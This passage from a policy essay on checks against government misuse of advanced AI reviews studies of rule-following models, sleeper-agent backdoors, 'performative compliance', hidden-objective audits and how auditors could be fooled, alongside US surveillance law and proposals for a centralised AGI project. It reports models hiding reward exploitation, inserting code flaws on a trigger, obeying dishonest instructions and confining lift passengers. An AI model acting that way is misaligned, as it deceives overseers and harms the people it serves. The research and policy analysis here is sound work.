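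The models helped more often with requests to evade bad rules (24.6 percent) than with requests to evade fair ones (4.2 percent). They helped most often, 32.9 percent of the time, when the authority was illegitimate. Grok 4 helped with 58 percent of the requests to evade bad rules, but also with a third of those to evade fair ones, so it was more permissive rather than better at telling the two apart. The GPT-5.4 models helped with only 8 to 11 percent of the requests to evade bad rules.

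A model that obeys rules simply because they are rules could be useful to someone who seizes power illegally. A leader who has dissolved the legislature makes the rules himself, so it is his opponents who need to evade them, like the journalist in one test case who works under authoritarian censorship. The model might enforce the leader's decrees and refuse to help the journalist. O'Keefe and colleagues would partly avoid this by giving priority to constitutional law, under which an unconstitutional decree isn't valid. The AI would still have to recognise that the decree was unconstitutional, perhaps after the leader had replaced the judges who would have ruled against it.

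These results don't show that models would obey a usurper, because Pattison and colleagues tested requests from users, not orders from officials. They also chose only cases of obvious injustice. Real users often exaggerate or leave things out, so a model that broke rules whenever someone gave it a persuasive story would create other dangers.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested something closer to orders in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025). They instructed people and language models to cheat on someone else's behalf in a dice game and a tax-reporting game. The models carried out fully dishonest instructions much more often than the people did. Explicitly banning the specific kind of cheating reduced it among the models more than a general appeal to ethics did. The stakes were tiny and developers have since released better models, but the result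 is evidence against assuming that an AI will refuse at least as often as a person.

Much less public evidence exists on what the newest models do when an official asks for help seizing power. A convincing test would disguise the order's purpose, split the order among several copies of the model, and use the version the government runs.

### One rule, several readings

Even a model that tries to obey the law must decide what the law means. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4 played a robot that operates a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. A passenger said that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple then asked to go to the lobby, the model locked them in the lift for their own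 safety. Later it interpreted the same rule differently and let them out, reasoning that keeping them there might do more harm.

Human judges disagree about laws too, but courts have ways to limit the disagreement. They follow precedent, higher courts correct lower ones, and judges can strike down a criminal law that is too vague. AI developers have few equivalents. In one common training method, a model judges which of two answers better fits a written principle, and its judgments become training data. If the principle is vague, as in "less risky for humanity in the long run", the model may learn from inconsistent judgments, with no appeal process to correct them.

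He and his colleagues tried two remedies borrowed from law. They rewrote ambiguous rules to reduce disagreement, as a government agency does when it issues detailed regulations, and they told models which method of interpretation to use, as judges follow established principles for reading statutes. In tests on 5,000 scenarios from real chatbot conversations, each remedy made a panel of models agree significantly more often on whether a response complied with a rule.

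Every model on a panel could make the same mistake, so their agreement wouldn't prove them right. The second remedy also shows how a government could interfere without changing the rules. If an official instructed an AI to resolve doubts as the president's lawyers would, it might approve the protest audits while following the law as it interpreted it. So the public would need to see the instructions on interpretation as well as the rules.

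### Secret loyalties and alignment audits

A secret loyalty would defeat all these rules. Suppose an AI refuses every illegal order in testing, but someone has trained it to make an exception for one person. Even with an excellent specification and accurate test results, the system would still obey that person's illegal orders. Ordinary safety training may not remove this loyalty. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training.

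An AI system could deceive its evaluators about whether it follows the law without anyone having planned the deception. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) accepts that the law could impose duties on AI without making it a legal person, but doubts that developers can ensure that AI keeps obeying the law. She warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent follows the law while it is being evaluated and breaks it when oversight weakens.

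An alignment audit is a search for hidden objectives of this kind. Auditors question the model in many situations, including ones where it seems to be unobserved, and look for odd patterns in its answers. They can search its training data for material that might have taught it the objective. They can also examine its internal calculations for signs of concepts absent from its answers.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether auditors could find a hidden objective in a language model. They trained a model to exploit errors in the system that graded its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, because it had learned to expect higher grades for chocolate. Four teams who didn't know the objective then had three days to find it. The three teams with access to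 the model's weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

This is encouraging for auditors with full access, but a government might well keep the weights and data of a military model secret. The teams also knew there was something to find, and the training data contained strong clues, which a careful plotter would try to hide from auditors.

Later research has tried to automate auditing. Anthropic researchers reported in July 2025 that an AI auditor found the same model's hidden objective in 13 percent of its attempts. Combining the findings of many attempts raised the rate to 42 percent. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with hidden behaviours, including secret loyalties to a country, which the models didn't admit when asked. Auditing was harder when the developers had trained a model specifically not to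 confess, and some tools that worked well when tested on their own gave an AI auditor little help. An audit that finds a secret loyalty is therefore much stronger evidence than one that finds nothing.

### Objections and replies

A government can ask for a model that lacks the refusal rules. The US government already uses models that Anthropic's published constitution doesn't fully cover, and anyone who holds a model's weights can weaken its refusals with further training. Abiri concludes that even the most principled company document "cannot constrain state power". O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the law should therefore impose the duty to refuse. Congress could bar agencies from using agents that fail the test, courts could cancel decisions made by AI henchmen, and chips could be designed to block uncertified agents. These measures require a legislature that wants the rules and an examiner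 whom the president doesn't control. Without both, the rules mainly delay misuse, because somebody has to ask engineers to remove the refusals, and the engineers can object or tell a journalist.

Lawful acts can also end democracy. Hungary's government passed many of its changes through parliament, and a law-following AI would have helped draft them. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that such AIs "would not be angels". But governments that abuse their power often break the law as well, as Australian officials did when they ignored lawyers' doubts about the Robodebt scheme. An AI that refused to calculate debts without legal authority could have stopped it in its first week. The AI would also need something like Anthropic's test of legitimacy to catch abuses that are entirely legal.

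That gives political power to whoever writes the test. Abiri objects that Anthropic gave itself the final say over Claude's values, although people in dozens of countries use Claude. O'Keefe and colleagues share the concern, and cite the pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943 that Google's Gemini produced in 2024 after it was adjusted to show more diversity. The pictures, they write, convinced many people that developers were imposing their politics. They prefer the law to a developer's values because elected legislators make it and courts can settle disputes about it. Relying on the law answers much of the objection, but the developer still chooses how the model learns to interpret the law.

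Abiri would let the public write the principles. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for an AI. About half of the public's rules overlapped with Anthropic's own principles, and a model trained on the public's version was less biased on nine social measures and performed equally well on language and reasoning. Abiri stresses the half that differed, although lists with quite different wording and emphasis can still produce similar models. Abiri and colleagues also point out that participants proposed contradictory rules. One said AI should accept people of all races and orientations, while another said developers shouldn't train it on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. The developers had to decide how to reconcile such rules, which returned some of the power to the company.

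The objection is weakest when the refusals are few and concern acts that nearly every democracy forbids, such as jailing opponents without trial. Training an AI to refuse these gives its developer little influence over ordinary policy. The government can also still ask people to do the work, as leaders have always had to, provided the agency involved employs enough people who know how.

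## Can law, courts and legislatures oversee a government that uses advanced AI?

A contract that allows all lawful uses, or an AI system that refuses only illegal orders, protects people no better than the law does. US law leaves a lot unrestricted. At a Senate hearing in March 2026, Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, asked FBI Director Kash Patel to promise not to buy Americans' location data. Patel replied that the FBI "uses all tools" and buys commercially available information, according to FedScoop's *Privacy advocates sound alarm on ‘data broker loophole’ used by FBI* (2026). A spokesperson later pointed out that Patel hadn't specifically said the FBI buys location data.

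Data brokers gather information from phone apps and websites and sell it to almost anyone. Police need a warrant to get a phone company's records of where someone has been, but when they buy similar records from a broker, they usually don't ask a judge. Bowman and Dwyer (2026) estimate that the federal government spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year on such data, and possibly billions. AI makes the data much more useful because it can search everyone's records at once to work out who attended a protest or visits a particular mosque.

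The Supreme Court came close to this issue on 29 June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a robbery had made Google hand over the location of every phone within 150 metres of a credit union around the time of the crime. The government argued that this was not a search, because the data covered only two hours and users had voluntarily given it to Google. The Court rejected both arguments by six votes to three. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) explains that the reasoning could also protect emails, documents and calendars stored on a company's servers.

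The Court didn't decide whether the government may buy data that it would need a warrant to demand. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, think it makes little sense for a payment to remove a constitutional right. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, said at the hearing that if anyone can buy the data, the FBI should be able to use it to catch a child molester. He compared the data to rubbish left on the kerb, which police may search. But people know when they throw something away, and few know what data a torch app sells. Laperruque's comparison is better: agents can't search a flat by paying the landlord for the key. Cotton has a point that it would be odd to let advertisers buy what the police can't, but that is also a reason to restrict the sales.

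Courts are unlikely to settle the question soon. Agencies buy the data secretly, so the people affected rarely find out. Cases can also take years, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Chatrie* about seven years after the warrant was issued. A bipartisan bill introduced in March, the Government Surveillance Reform Act, would require federal agencies to get a warrant before buying Americans' data.

Purchased data also seems to have been part of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. EPIC's *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* describes a *New York Times* story reporting that the Pentagon wanted to be able to analyse bulk commercial data on Americans, including their locations and web browsing. Officials said the law already forbids mass surveillance of Americans. But as Just Security points out, this is only reassuring if "surveillance" includes analysing data the government has bought.

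No general federal statute limits how agencies may use AI to analyse information about citizens. The Privacy Act of 1974 mainly covers files that officials look up by a person's name or number, so it fits poorly with software that can find a person from a description. In 2024, intelligence agencies got interim guidance that, according to *The Collection Fallacy* (Feldman, 2026), applied their existing privacy rules to large AI models for the first time. The executive branch wrote this guidance for itself and can change it.

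### Searching Americans' messages without a warrant

Congress has regulated foreign-intelligence surveillance much more closely. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence write procedures for choosing foreign targets abroad and handling their communications. A secret court reviews the procedures and can approve them for up to a year. Agencies then choose the targets themselves (349,823 in 2025), and American companies hand over the targets' emails and calls. Many of these emails and calls are with Americans. The FBI can search the collection for a particular American without a warrant.

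Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026 after Democrats refused to renew it while Bill Pulte, a housing official loyal to Trump, was acting director of national intelligence. The surveillance continues because the court had approved another year of it in March. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders stay valid until they run out, in this case on 17 March 2027. After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

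The FBI's count of its own searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The count may leave out an important kind of search, so the drop may be weaker evidence that internal rules worked than it appears. In its March ruling, the court reportedly objected to filters that let analysts narrow a large set of results to one American's messages. Analysts hadn't recorded this as a search, so nobody approved or audited it. The government missed a legal deadline of 13 September to publish the ruling or a summary, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. The Justice Department was reportedly appealing.

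AI could make the problem with the filters much worse. The rules on searches assume that an analyst types in an American's name, phone number or email address. An analyst with a language model could instead ask it what people in Detroit are saying about a strike, and get a summary of Americans' private messages without naming anyone. A court might well count this as a search, but it would first have to find out about it, so the system would need to log every question and the messages used to answer it.

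If Congress lets Section 702 lapse for good, agencies will still have Executive Order 12333, which permits bulk collection abroad. Just Security calls it broader than Section 702. Senators Cotton and Chuck Grassley have asked the administration to draft a new executive order, if necessary, to fill any gap. A lapse would therefore end the Section 702 programme and some of its protections, but not warrantless surveillance.

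### Rules for governments that use AI

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned governments and companies from using AI in certain ways. They may not score people on their social behaviour or personal traits and treat them badly in an unrelated setting as a result, for example by refusing housing to someone who returned library books late. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places, except to find certain victims, prevent an imminent attack or threat to life, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes. Even then, a national law must permit it and a judge or independent authority must approve it, though in an emergency police can start first and request approval within 24 hours.

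In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law that let the government ban Pride marches and let police identify participants with facial recognition. Civil liberties groups said this broke the AI Act. The government could argue that the Act's stricter rules for "live" recognition don't cover comparing photographs after a march. Very large crowds marched in Budapest that June anyway, and police announced that they wouldn't punish the participants, probably more because of the crowd's size than because of the Act.

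The AI Act has other weaknesses as a check on governments. Each country decides how far its own public bodies can be fined. The Act exempts systems built for national security. It does apply if police use one to investigate ordinary crime, but outsiders may not know that they are doing so. And because the Act covers only AI, it probably wouldn't apply to a scheme with automation as simple as Robodebt's.

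The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, has written a treaty on AI and democracy. Countries that join it must make sure that AI isn't used to undermine democratic institutions, including the separation of powers and the independence of judges. It applies to public authorities and companies acting for them. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed it at once. It takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council members, and more than a year later it still didn't have enough. Countries that ratify it can exempt national security activities, but must still conduct them in line with their human rights obligations. The treaty has no court of its own, so the countries that join will mainly report to each other.

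In the United States, the White House's Office of Management and Budget sets rules for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. Under an April 2025 memorandum, agencies must test these systems before use, assess their likely effects, monitor them, train the staff who use them and give people a way to appeal. Agencies must stop using any system that doesn't comply. These rules would have exposed many of the problems that came to light too late in the Australian and Dutch scandals.

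But an agency's own chief AI officer can waive a requirement on the ground that meeting it would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct the agency's work. The officer must report waivers to the budget office and publish a summary. The rules exclude national security systems, and nobody can sue to enforce them. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) notes that the agencies' latest inventory lists 3,611 uses of AI, of which they classified 445 as high-impact. Because agencies classify their own systems, an agency can avoid the requirements by leaving a system out of that category.

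Audits give some reason to doubt that agencies will comply. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that 15 of 20 agencies had incomplete or inaccurate inventories of their AI. It also found that year that only 10 of the 196 FBI staff who had used a facial recognition service had completed training on it. Both audits predate the current rules. But in January 2026 Wired reported that ICE had classified Mobile Fortify, its face-matching app, as high-impact and had not finished the impact assessment. Agents were already using the app on people in the street. This may not have broken the rules, because agencies had until April to comply.

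### Congress after the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take over in January. They will be able to hold hearings, issue subpoenas and refuse funding without Republican votes. This matters because legislators often don't want to investigate a president from their own party. The legal scholars Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in 2006 that competition between parties, more than between branches of government, makes the American system of checks work. Germany's constitution partly avoids this problem by letting a quarter of the members of parliament force an inquiry.

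The new majority will still find it hard to pass laws, since Trump can veto a bill and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override him. Section 702 is unusual because it has an expiry date. If Congress does nothing, the president loses the power it grants, so he has to negotiate to keep it. An expiry date on any law that lets the government use AI against its citizens would require later presidents to negotiate too.

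Some leading Democrats would rather not use this advantage. Jim Himes, who is due to chair the House Intelligence Committee, wants to renew Section 702 before the new Congress meets. According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, he said he had warned officials that "it's going to be a very different 702" if they waited. Mark Warner, his counterpart in the Senate, thinks the renewal can pass this year only as part of a larger bill. Wyden and other critics want a warrant requirement first. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) quotes Wyden as saying he had never felt so close to real reform. As of 18 November, negotiators hadn't settled whether to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill.

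The coalition opposing a quick renewal, which includes the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argues in a letter that "constitutional protections should not depend on who is president", according to Banner and Backbone's *Will Congress Renew Warrantless Spying Before Democrats Take Over?*. In June, however, Democrats withdrew their support for renewal because they distrusted one official, and many were ready to restore it once he had gone, although the powers hadn't changed.

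Congress has more direct control over money. For 2027 the administration asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure and $53.6 billion to expand drone production. It wanted Congress to approve both through reconciliation, which lets a bare majority of the Senate approve spending outside the annual budget. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that House appropriators, then led by Republicans, called the overall strategy "risky and uncoordinated". A ministry that needs new money every year has to answer legislators' questions each time, but if it gets a large sum in advance, it can ignore them until the money runs out.

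To ask useful questions, legislators need to know what the agencies are doing. Members of the intelligence committees can see many secrets but generally can't discuss them in public, and most other members have few staff with the necessary clearances. Wyden told colleagues in April that the surveillance court had found "major compliance problems". More than six months later he was still demanding that the administration release the ruling. If officials ignore a subpoena, Congress can refer them for prosecution, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. Congress can also sue, but the case may take longer than the two years between elections.

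### What courts can review

Judges, unlike legislators, can order the government to stop. But someone first has to bring a case and, as with the monitoring of visa holders, show a specific injury. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 by lawyers and journalists who spoke to likely targets abroad. They couldn't prove that the government had intercepted their calls, because that was secret. People would have the same difficulty challenging an AI system that, without their knowledge, lowers their priority for a visa or raises their chance of an audit.

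People who face criminal charges can sometimes challenge the evidence, which has led to the most important rulings on Section 702. A federal appeals court in New York suggested in 2019 that searching the collected communications for an American's might require its own justification, and a trial judge agreed in December 2024. The surveillance court has rejected the argument that such searches require a warrant, according to Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April*. Until the Supreme Court decides the question, the court that supervises the programme will require less of the government than the other two courts.

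The surveillance court usually hears only from the government. It can appoint outside lawyers to argue the other side in important cases, but the people under surveillance aren't there to correct mistakes. Even so, its judges found the problem with the filters, which suggests that access to the facts can sometimes matter more for a court's oversight than open proceedings.

Judges also tend to accept what officials tell them about security. Few want to overrule a general during a war, and the D.C. Circuit gave the Pentagon considerable leeway in the Anthropic case. Deference has shrunk in ordinary cases, where since 2024 courts have not had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The executive can also claim that a lawsuit would reveal state secrets, which sometimes ends the case before a court examines whether officials acted legally. Even when a court does rule against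 the government, it can't easily repair the damage. If officials use AI to harass opposition donors before an election, a ruling two years later won't cause the election to be held again.

### Inspectors general and whistleblowers

Inspectors general investigate agencies from the inside, so they can read secret files without suing for them. The Justice Department's inspector general checked the FBI's searches for Americans and found in October 2025 that 98.6 percent had complied with the rules. He also found that the FBI's auditing office was understaffed, and wouldn't say that the bureau's problems were "entirely in the past". FBI Director Kash Patel soon publicized a compliance rate above 99 percent, but Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* objects that an audit can't catch searches nobody logged.

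A president can dismiss these investigators. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general at once, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. A federal judge later ruled that the dismissals were illegal but refused to reinstate them, partly because the president could give notice and dismiss them again. Also in January 2025, Trump removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews surveillance programmes, and left it without enough members to take official action.

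Congress may now find it harder to protect such watchdogs. On the day the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie*, it ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress can't shield the leaders of independent regulatory agencies from dismissal by the president. Caputo sees this as part of an effort to make government easier to understand, because voters know whom to blame when one person is responsible. This reasoning has some merit, since an official who answers to nobody isn't democratic either. But voters need to know what the president's agencies are doing before they can blame him for it, and he can now dismiss more of the people who might tell them.

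Whistleblowers can disclose that information when nobody else will, but they take a serious risk. An intelligence employee with an urgent concern can report it to an inspector general, who passes credible complaints to the agency's head to be sent to Congress. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence withheld a complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine from Congress until news of it became public. Intelligence employees usually can't sue if their agency punishes them, so they depend on the executive branch to protect them from retaliation by its own agencies. The government has also created a category called Schedule Policy/Career for career officials it can dismiss without the usual procedures and appeals.

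*Liberty by Design* (Fisher, 2025) warns that a highly automated agency may have no whistleblowers. AI systems that report illegal orders to an inspector general could partly replace them, but only if the president couldn't dismiss the inspector general for acting on the reports.

### Dividing suppliers and command

Every overseer discussed so far can act too late, so Forethought also recommends preventing any small group from gaining the means to seize power. It suggests that governments buy critical AI systems from several developers, and that no single person should control enough military AI to carry out a coup.

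Using several suppliers can protect against a hidden loyalty that one developer has built into its systems. Suppose each developer independently has a 5 percent chance (an invented figure) of having made its systems secretly loyal to a plotter. If one company supplies the whole army, the plotter has a 5 percent chance of controlling the army's AI. If three companies each supply a third, his chance of controlling at least two-thirds falls to about 0.7 percent, but his chance of controlling at least one-third rises to 14 percent. So using several suppliers helps only if the other two-thirds would resist a disloyal third.

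The suppliers must also be independent of one another. Three companies that build their products on the same model, or run them in one company's data centres, could all fail at once. A government that wants diversity would have to check where each product comes from, and accept higher costs and systems that work less well together.

Dividing command is harder in the United States because the constitution makes the president commander-in-chief. Congress probably couldn't give another official an equal right to direct a war abroad. It has more latitude over the use of soldiers inside the country, where statutes already restrict how they may enforce the law. State governors, for example, command the National Guard unless the president calls it into federal service. Trump called up California's Guard in 2025 over the governor's objection. That December the Supreme Court refused to let him deploy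 the Guard in Illinois while a lawsuit continued.

An equivalent rule for military robots could be partly technical. The robots could be designed not to operate against people inside the country unless two officials with separate keys approved, one of them outside the president's chain of command. Nuclear missile crews already work in pairs so that no single officer can launch. But that rule restrains only the crew, and the president can order a launch alone. A two-key rule for domestic use of AI would offer little protection if one person could dismiss both keyholders.

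Rulers have long divided their armies to protect themselves from coups, often by creating a separate presidential guard. The political scientist Erica De Bruin found that such rival forces make coups less likely to succeed, but that creating a new one can provoke officers into attempting a coup. A rival force may also be loyal to the ruler personally. This suggests that a democracy should divide command of military AI systems before they exist, when no general would lose power, and make each part answer to a different institution.

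### AI for the overseers

An agency that makes millions of decisions with AI could overwhelm a few hundred human auditors, but an AI auditor could read every case. Suppose the agency decides 10 million cases a year and secretly treats 10,000 people worse because of their politics. If human auditors check 1,000 cases at random, they would see one of these on average, and there is a 37 percent chance that they would see none.

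Fisher argues in general terms that laws alone could not restrain a president with superintelligence, so legislatures and courts need AI to strengthen their own oversight, with people still in charge. He would design the system on the assumption that voters will one day elect a would-be tyrant.

Caputo thinks government has struggled with the same problem since 1887, when the US Congress created its first modern regulator to control the railways. Agencies need expertise to deal with complicated technology, but this makes their decisions hard for outsiders to follow. Courts have responded by demanding more records and reasons, which are now so long that they are hard to follow too. One recent change to an air pollution limit took three years, drew 700,000 public comments and came with a 200-page explanation. Caputo suggests that AI could help overseers search such records and find the assumptions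 that matter.

Caputo would require a dossier for every AI system used in an official decision, with its purpose, test results, monitoring and version history. The version history matters because a supplier may replace a model between a decision and the appeal, and an auditor needs to test the one that made the decision. He also proposes a rule for when an update counts as a change in the law. If a new model started rejecting disability claims that the old one accepted, for example, the agency would have to go through the legal process for changing a rule. He would have courts defer to agencies that have audited their AI against set standards of accuracy, fairness and quality, so that one good audit could support thousands of decisions.

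To detect political abuse, an AI auditor would need the dossier, the instructions that officials gave the system, the logs of what it did and a working copy to test. It could then give the copy pairs of invented files that were identical except for a donation to the opposition, and check whether the results differed. A human auditor could do this too, but not for hundreds of systems after every update. In Robodebt, software that compared the department's debts with the tribunal's unpublished decisions might have found the flaw in the averaging within weeks.

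If the White House controls the auditor, it can stop the auditor from examining the president. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office would be a better place for it, because the office's head serves a 15-year term and can't be dismissed by the president alone. The Supreme Court has ruled that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws, so the office could report abuses but couldn't order an agency to stop. The minority party should also be able to use the auditor, because otherwise a legislature loyal to the president could leave it switched off.

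The auditor could still fail. It sees only what the executive gives it, so officials could keep an abusive system off the inventory or run it on a classified network. They could also hide instructions in the records telling the auditor to report nothing wrong. If the auditor runs on the same model as the agency's system, it may have the same blind spots or hidden loyalty. Agencies would also learn to pass its tests. The judicial deference to audits that Caputo proposes could then make matters worse, because judges would hesitate to question a certified system, and a government that controlled the standards would in effect decide how closely the courts could examine it.

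Giving anyone an AI that reads all of a government's files also puts citizens' privacy at risk. A legislator could use it to look up a rival's tax returns, so another institution would need to check logs of the auditor's searches. People would also still have to act on the auditor's reports. Australian officials set aside lawyers' warnings about Robodebt for years, and they might have done the same with warnings that came faster.

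### The cost in speed and secrecy

Security officials argue that this kind of oversight would hurt a democracy competing against states that have none. According to Michigan Public (2026), the government says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702. KIOS's *No deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) reports that Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, told Congress in January that requiring a separate warrant for information the government already holds would be a mistake when terrorism or espionage is at stake. The same reasoning applies to AI. A general who has to wait for a second approval may lose to one who doesn't, and foreign spies can try to recruit each additional person who knows how a military system works.

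The number of warrants would probably be manageable. The FBI's 7,413 searches in 2025 come to about 30 each working day, though the true figure may be higher because of the filters, and other agencies search the collection too. Baker's objection about evidence is stronger. At the start of an investigation, agents may not have probable cause, and they search to find out whether someone is relevant. A warrant rule would stop some of those searches, including a few that would have prevented an attack. Exceptions for emergencies and for victims who consent would reduce this harm but not eliminate it.

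Logs, audits and version histories can record what an AI system does without making a commander wait, and cleared inspectors can read them in secret. Limits on using military AI inside the country have little effect on a war abroad. Even the lapse of Section 702 did less harm than officials had feared, at least while existing orders lasted. Jay Clayton, who runs the intelligence agencies and the Super Intelligence Force, testified in November that the lapse hadn't substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected. He still wanted a prompt renewal, in case companies stopped cooperating.

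Fisher regards the race with China as existential and wants the United States to modernise its army and government with AI while strengthening oversight. Stronger oversight would also help the military, because an army whose robots obey whoever holds one password is an excellent target for a foreign intelligence service. Separate keys and independent audits would slow down a hostile hacker as well as a disloyal president.

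## If a government runs the leading AI project, how can its power be limited?

The United States has not centralised its leading AI development in one project, even with the Genesis Mission. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists three ways officials could do so: nationalising AI companies, starting a separate government project, or forming a partnership with private developers, which might later turn into full nationalisation.

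The government might be able to stop rival companies from training competitive models without taking them over. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that the president could perhaps use the Defense Production Act to direct scarce computing power to the government's project. It's disputed whether the Act allows this without the agreement of Congress or the courts.

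The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commission advises Congress on relations with China. It wanted multiyear contracts for AI companies and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for the supplies they need, according to MeriTalk. Snider's *The New Cold War* (2024) describes the plan as a public-private partnership. The plan didn't settle who would command the finished AI.

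In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) examine how a national project might work. They interviewed more than 100 people, including AI researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. They think the Department of Energy would probably own the project because it has experience with supercomputers and nuclear secrets. But most of the energy and security specialists they consulted doubted that the government could run it day to day, so AI companies would do much of the work.

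### Security and an end to the domestic race

Harris and Harris claim that the leading American AI companies are all "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has access to their secrets. One researcher told them that colleagues joked about working for the leading Chinese AI lab. Most of the witnesses are anonymous and parts of the published report are blacked out, so outsiders can't check the claim. But some cases are public, such as that of a former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets for Chinese firms. If spies can copy each advance, the United States gains little from being ahead. A national project could move the work to remote, specially built data centres with vetted staff, and government agents could pursue the people trying to break in.

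A single project would also remove much of the domestic pressure to race. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's safety policy at the time allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. The director of a single project could stop after a warning sign without losing to another American company, and inspectors would have one set of safety rules to enforce. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Davidson and Hadshar add that pooling the West's computing power might increase its lead over China. A larger lead would let the West pause for longer at the most dangerous stage.

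Critics of a national project also have to compare it with what would otherwise happen. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) warns that a national project could undermine democracy, but it also objects to private companies making decisions that could affect all of humanity. Voters would find it no easier to remove a chief executive who controlled a superintelligence than a president who did.

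### One project and no rivals

Davidson and Hadshar, who also co-wrote the Forethought report on AI-enabled coups, tentatively conclude that a single project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate too much power. Today, if one company claims that its model has no secret loyalties, its rivals have the expertise to test the claim and a commercial reason to expose a lie. A single project would have no such rivals. It would also have less reason to sell its best models, so its leaders could more easily keep exclusive access to them. A president could also involve himself more closely in one project than in five.

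The project's design could limit some of its power. The project might only train and safety-test models, while many companies adapted them and competed to sell them. Congress could forbid it to lobby, buy advertising or invest in the media. But the project's leaders would follow such rules only as long as somebody enforced them, whereas a company has to sell good products to survive.

Secrecy would make enforcement harder. Harris and Harris want strong democratic oversight, but they accept that the group in control would have to stay small to prevent leaks. They would also combine the project with secret operations to disrupt Chinese AI development from the first day. They recommend letting the project carry over money from year to year, which they admit would take some budget power away from Congress. Legislators can refuse to fund a project even when they know little about it, so this funding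 arrangement would weaken one of the checks that secrecy damages least.

The benefits of centralising are also uncertain. Teams inside a single project might still race each other, and regulation could slow several companies down without merging them. China might respond by centralising its own AI development and trying harder to steal American models. The project is unlikely to start in secret, because everyone Harris and Harris spoke to agreed that its energy use would be impossible to hide. Davidson and Hadshar say they could easily be wrong, for example if only a centralised project could protect its models from theft.

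### Power over other countries

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains how a national project might also escape the control of other countries. Whoever runs the first AGI project decides whom the AI obeys. If the AI quickly improved to superintelligence, the project might automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and prevent anyone from building a rival. It would then be a world government in practice, and other countries would regain their power only if its leaders chose to return it.

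A company running the leading AI project is less likely to gain unchecked power, because its own government could see what was happening and take over the company. No higher authority could take over a government's project. Other countries could still threaten war or refuse to supply equipment for making chips.

All this assumes extremely fast progress concentrated in one place, which Forethought thinks nobody can rule out. Even the fear of such progress could harm democracy. Foreign governments that expected to lose their independence might try to steal the model or bomb the data centres, and a president facing such threats would have good arguments for more secrecy and emergency powers.

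Forethought concludes that this danger is a reason to prefer a government-led project to a private one, specifically a project led by a coalition of democracies under a temporary agreement. If one member became authoritarian, the others could resist it. Forethought cares less about including every country, because going from one ruler to a coalition representing 100 million people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while going from several hundred million people to the whole world multiplies it by only about ten. This is a good argument against dictatorship, but it understates the exclusion of billions of people, since a voter in India with no say in the project would have little reason to care how many Canadians had one.

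### Which safety features would limit political abuse

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a centralised US AI project safer, without taking a position on whether the United States should centralise AI development. She announces four priorities but describes only three. She says the project should keep assessing how hard it is to make powerful AI behave as intended, remain willing to abandon the race, and plan from the start for what happens after AGI. The last priority is partly political but mainly concerns how the United States would treat its adversaries, who she says should keep their sovereignty.

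She then proposes seven safety features:

1. Technical teams report dangerous capabilities quickly to the leadership, and employees can formally dissent without revealing their names.
2. Any member of the technical staff can halt a training run, although a longer pause needs approval from more senior people.
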